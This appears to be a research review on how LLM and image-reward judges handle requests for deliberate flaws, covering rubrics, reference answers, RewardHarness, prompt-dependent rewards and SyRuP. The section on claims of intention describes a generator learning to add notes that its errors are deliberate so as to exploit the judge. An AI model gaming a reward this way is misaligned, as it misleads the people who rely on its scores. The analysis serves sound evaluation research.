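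A judge that sees the task may still give unhelpful feedback. On arithmetic problems, 88% of the first solutions were correct, and 86% were correct after revision with feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had seen the problem. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same information, improved results on all three benchmarks used for revision. Simply instructing the model to revise, without feedback, did no harm on IFEval but cut arithmetic accuracy to 69%.

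### Requirements, questions and reference answers

Kumar and colleagues judged 166 answers under every combination of several inputs to separate the inputs' effects. They credited each input with its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For the language-model judge, the whole gain in errors found came from showing the source. Stating the requirements, which defined what counted as a defect, reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per correct answer. This figure is rough because only 33 of the answers were correct. Showing the user's question improved neither measure.

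The result on requirements is encouraging for requested deviations, since penalizing one is a kind of false alarm. A similar change to the judge's instructions helped on IFEval. Asking whether an answer satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, reduced the judge's rate of false complaints about satisfied constraints from 55% to 41%. However, 41% is still high for a judge that has the instruction, and the revised answers were no better overall.

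A correct reference answer can make a judge worse. On the news summaries, a judge given only the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769, but adding a good human-written summary lowered it to 0.618. The share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, replacing the source with the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.852 to 0.919. Requests for ugliness or bad spelling are more like summaries, because many different outputs would satisfy them. A judge given one childishly spelled story as a reference might penalise another story for misspelling different words.

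Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 results went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their cybernetics-based theory failed, but the comparisons with and without the source held up much better.

The seven benchmarks cover errors against a source, translation errors, checkable constraints and arithmetic. None includes requests for ugly or nonsensical output. The argument that a judge can't use information it doesn't have applies equally to a request for a blurred picture, but the improvement may be much larger or smaller.

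### Criteria written for each request

If a judge's rubric always rewards clear and correct prose, showing the judge a request for bad spelling gives it conflicting criteria. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the judge and its rubric together as the evaluator, so one model with two rubrics counts as two evaluators. One way to avoid the conflict is therefore to write a new rubric for each request.

For a story written in a six-year-old's spelling, the rubric might include questions about whether the misspellings match the sound of the words, whether a reader can still follow the plot, and whether there are slips a child would be unlikely to make, such as a misplaced semicolon. A judge can use these questions to tell childish spelling from careless typing, which a general question about spelling would not make possible.

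But someone has to choose the right criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. It finds that language models have more trouble ranking criteria than generating them. For a strange request, a model might generate the decisive criterion and then discard it in favour of more familiar ones.

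*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the list, even when the answer stays the same. A question about polished prose could therefore affect the verdict on childish spelling. Asking each question separately avoids this. Pan and colleagues found that separate questions with explicit reasoning also made different judges more consistent with one another.

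### How RewardHarness learned to accept surreal scenes

A system can also learn when a request should change the criteria by studying its mistakes. *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator for edited images that improves by rewriting its own guidelines. It starts with no guidelines and about 100 examples of people's preferences between edits. A small vision-language model compares the edits, and a Claude model examines its reasoning for the causes of errors, then proposes a change to the guidelines or to a set of analysis tools. The system keeps the change only if accuracy rises on held-out examples.

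Under an early guideline on realism, "cartoonish or heavily stylized outputs score 1-2" if the original was a realistic photograph, unless the user had asked for a change of style. This exception did not cover realistic pictures of impossible things. The vision-language model kept marking down surreal edits that users had explicitly requested, so its scores disagreed with the human choices. The Claude model identified the pattern, and the guideline now includes the instruction "DO NOT penalize for being unrealistic" for requested surreal scenes, such as polar bears in a savannah. Bad blending, floating objects, distorted textures and warped faces still lower the score.

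With the full system's final guidelines and tools, the vision-language model averaged 45.7% on four tests of agreement with human preferences, up from 30.3% without them. The same model fine-tuned on 200,000 comparisons averaged 42.0%. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the change to the realism guideline contributed. The system also accepted changes based on only about 30 held-back examples, so one or two could decide whether it kept a guideline.

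The new exemption covers a picture's content but not its technical quality. If a user asks for a portrait with a warped face and visible seams, as if made in a cheap editing program, the guideline still lists both as faults. One printed version also includes the instruction "Prefer fewer artifacts over strict prompt compliance", which would favour a clean portrait that ignored the request.

Another printed version applies that preference only when both images follow the instruction. The rule would then no longer favor the clean portrait, but the judge would still prefer whichever of two faithful portraits had less obvious seams. The system could in principle learn another exemption, but only if its examples included requests for artifacts in which people chose the images that had them.

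### Combining preferences with questions about the prompt

The October 2026 system by Ban and colleagues uses prompt-dependent criteria to train image generators. For each training prompt, a language model wrote an average of 18 yes-or-no questions about whether the picture contains what the user requested. For "strict" prompts, which leave little room for additions, it also wrote questions about unwanted content. The total reward is

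$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

where the three terms measure general preference, requested content and freedom from unwanted content. The system puts each on a common scale before adding them. The switch $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others, and the bar on the first term means that a detector can cancel a positive preference score.

A Gemini model compared pictures from each trained generator with pictures from the original FLUX.2 generator:

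| Rewards used in training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| The same, plus unwanted content for every prompt | 60.5% |
| The same, plus unwanted content for strict prompts only | 64.2% |

With PickScore as the preference model, penalising unwanted content for every prompt gave a win rate of 52.0%, and applying the penalty only to strict prompts gave 58.1%. So it helps to consider how much freedom a prompt allows. The best version averaged two trained generators and won 66.0% of comparisons. It also gained 69 points on a public leaderboard where people vote without knowing which model made each picture. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

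Ban and colleagues noticed that training sometimes led generators to add garbled text nobody had requested, so they added a detector for it. The win rate was 52.6% when generators got a bonus for passing their detectors, compared with 63.5% when the detectors could only cancel preference scores.

The detector for excessive photorealism applies only to certain prompts, but the text detector applies to every picture. It tests whether the picture is free of "garbled, misspelled, or meaningless rendered text". If a user requests a bakery sign that reads "FRSH BRED", a picture that follows the request fails this test. A judge that has the prompt might excuse the spelling, but the test makes no exception for misspellings the user requested.

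Suppose the prompt has 18 content questions, only one of which concerns the spelling. A picture with the sign spelled "FRESH BREAD" fails only that question and loses 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. If content scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the picture with the requested misspelling leads by 0.37 on the common scale. Now suppose both pictures have a preference score of 0.5, but the detector cancels it for the picture with the misspelling. That picture then trails by 0.13, because the reward for following the prompt is smaller than the false penalty. Applying the detector only when the prompt does not request faulty text would prevent this.

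### A reward that attends to the system prompt

Reward models usually process the system prompt, the user's message and the answer as one long sequence, in which a short instruction about style can have little effect. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) keeps the system prompt separate. It adds a small network to a language model and trains it on about 65,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair follows the system prompt better than the other. Before each token is written, the network compares the text so far with the system prompt and gives every candidate token a score $r(v)$.

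The method then chooses among the ten tokens $v$ that the language model rates highest, by maximising

$$\ell(v) + 0.05\, r(v) + 2\,\big[\ell(v) - \ell_{\text{neutral}}(v)\big]$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the language model's own score for the token, and $\ell_{\text{neutral}}(v)$ is its score when a neutral system prompt replaces the real one. The bracket measures how much the real system prompt raises the token's score. If the system prompt bans commas, for example, the bracket should be negative for a comma. This is the same idea as comparing how likely an answer is with and without its request, applied to one token at a time.

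On a benchmark of varied system prompts, an LLM judge rated answers from 1 to 5 using a separate rubric for each prompt. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 3.25 alone, 3.43 with the reward, 3.68 with the bracketed term and 3.95 with both. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns, the method raised the rate at which the model satisfied the system prompt's rules from 6.5% to 25.0%. The model's score on IFEval rose from 31.5% to 41.2%, but the best competing methods did about as well.

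Kim and colleagues use the reward to guide writing, so these results don't show how well it would judge finished answers. They also found that on the examples used for tuning, the average rating fell from 3.91 with a weight of 0.05 on the reward to 2.24 with 0.5 and 1.46 with 1. Increasing the weight on a learned measure of fit can therefore make the output much worse, even when the measure helps at a low weight.

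### Vague requests

A judge with the full request may still lack enough information to choose a winner. Suppose a user wants a poster that looks "a bit rough". Poster A scores 9 for roughness and 4 for legibility, and poster B scores 5 and 8. If roughness has weight $w$ and legibility has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 4 + 5w, \qquad B = 8 - 3w$$

Poster A wins if $w$ is above one half, and poster B wins if it is below. The request doesn't specify $w$, so a judge that picks a winner has supplied its own preference.

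*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) counts a verdict as supported only if it holds under every weighting the rubric allows. Otherwise, the judge should state the trade-off it used. In tests, models without step-by-step reasoning invented majority rules when criteria conflicted, and a leading reasoning model still left out its trade-offs when judging real text. Measuring agreement with people does not reveal the problem, because a judge can share a person's taste even when the rubric does not support its verdict. For the poster, the judge could declare a tie, or the system could ask the user how rough it should be.

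### When the judge's taste outweighs the request

Even a clear request may not change the verdict. HPSv3 receives the prompt and still tends to score the clean picture higher. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, where they gave 13 LLM safety judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their existing judgments of safety.

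Seeing the request can give a judge the wrong expectation. On factual questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without the source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and grade others against it, though the wording of the two judge prompts also differed. A request for a "poem by a bad poet" might similarly lead a judge to expect one kind of bad poem and reject the rest.

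Training that shrinks the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt might help with learned taste, and so might a rubric that leaves out the usual standards of quality. A crossed test would show whether either worked.

### Faults that go beyond the request

Pictures can have the same problem as the sentence with one typo too many. If a user asks for a grainy photograph and gets one of a woman with six fingers on one hand, a judge that treats this as a request for a bad picture will wrongly give credit for the extra finger.

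The rule in RewardHarness that always penalises artifacts would catch the hand, but it might also penalise the grain. The system by Ban and colleagues includes a general question about unrequested objects and details only for strict prompts, so for most prompts it depends on the preference score to catch an extra finger. That score is a single number for the whole picture, and the requested grain may already have lowered it.

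A better rubric would check that each requested departure is present and that the rest of the output is unaffected. For the photograph, it could have one question on whether the grain is visible and another on whether the anatomy is normal. The second question matters more when a generator's first picture is poor in many ways, because a generator can easily satisfy a request for one flaw by making everything worse.

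### Claims of intention inside the output

A generator could add a note that its misspellings are deliberate, but the note is part of the output. A judge that relies on it instead of the request therefore has the same limits as an unconditional scorer.

Training would also make such notes useless if the judge gave higher scores to answers that included them. A note added only when a user had asked for misspellings would identify those answers perfectly, but training would encourage the generator to add it to every misspelled answer. The note would then no longer show which misspellings users had requested. *PReMISE* warns more generally that a rubric can predict people's preferences on ordinary answers and still reward answers that exploit its wording.

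The judge can still use a note to decide what to check. If the note says that the user wanted three typos, the judge can look for that instruction in the request. Kumar and colleagues tested a related safeguard for factual errors by requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before.

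Developers could similarly require a judge to quote the part of the request that calls for a departure before excusing it. This would work best for explicit requests. When a request only implies the departure, as a prompt written in dialect might, the judge may have no phrase to quote and would have to explain its inference instead.
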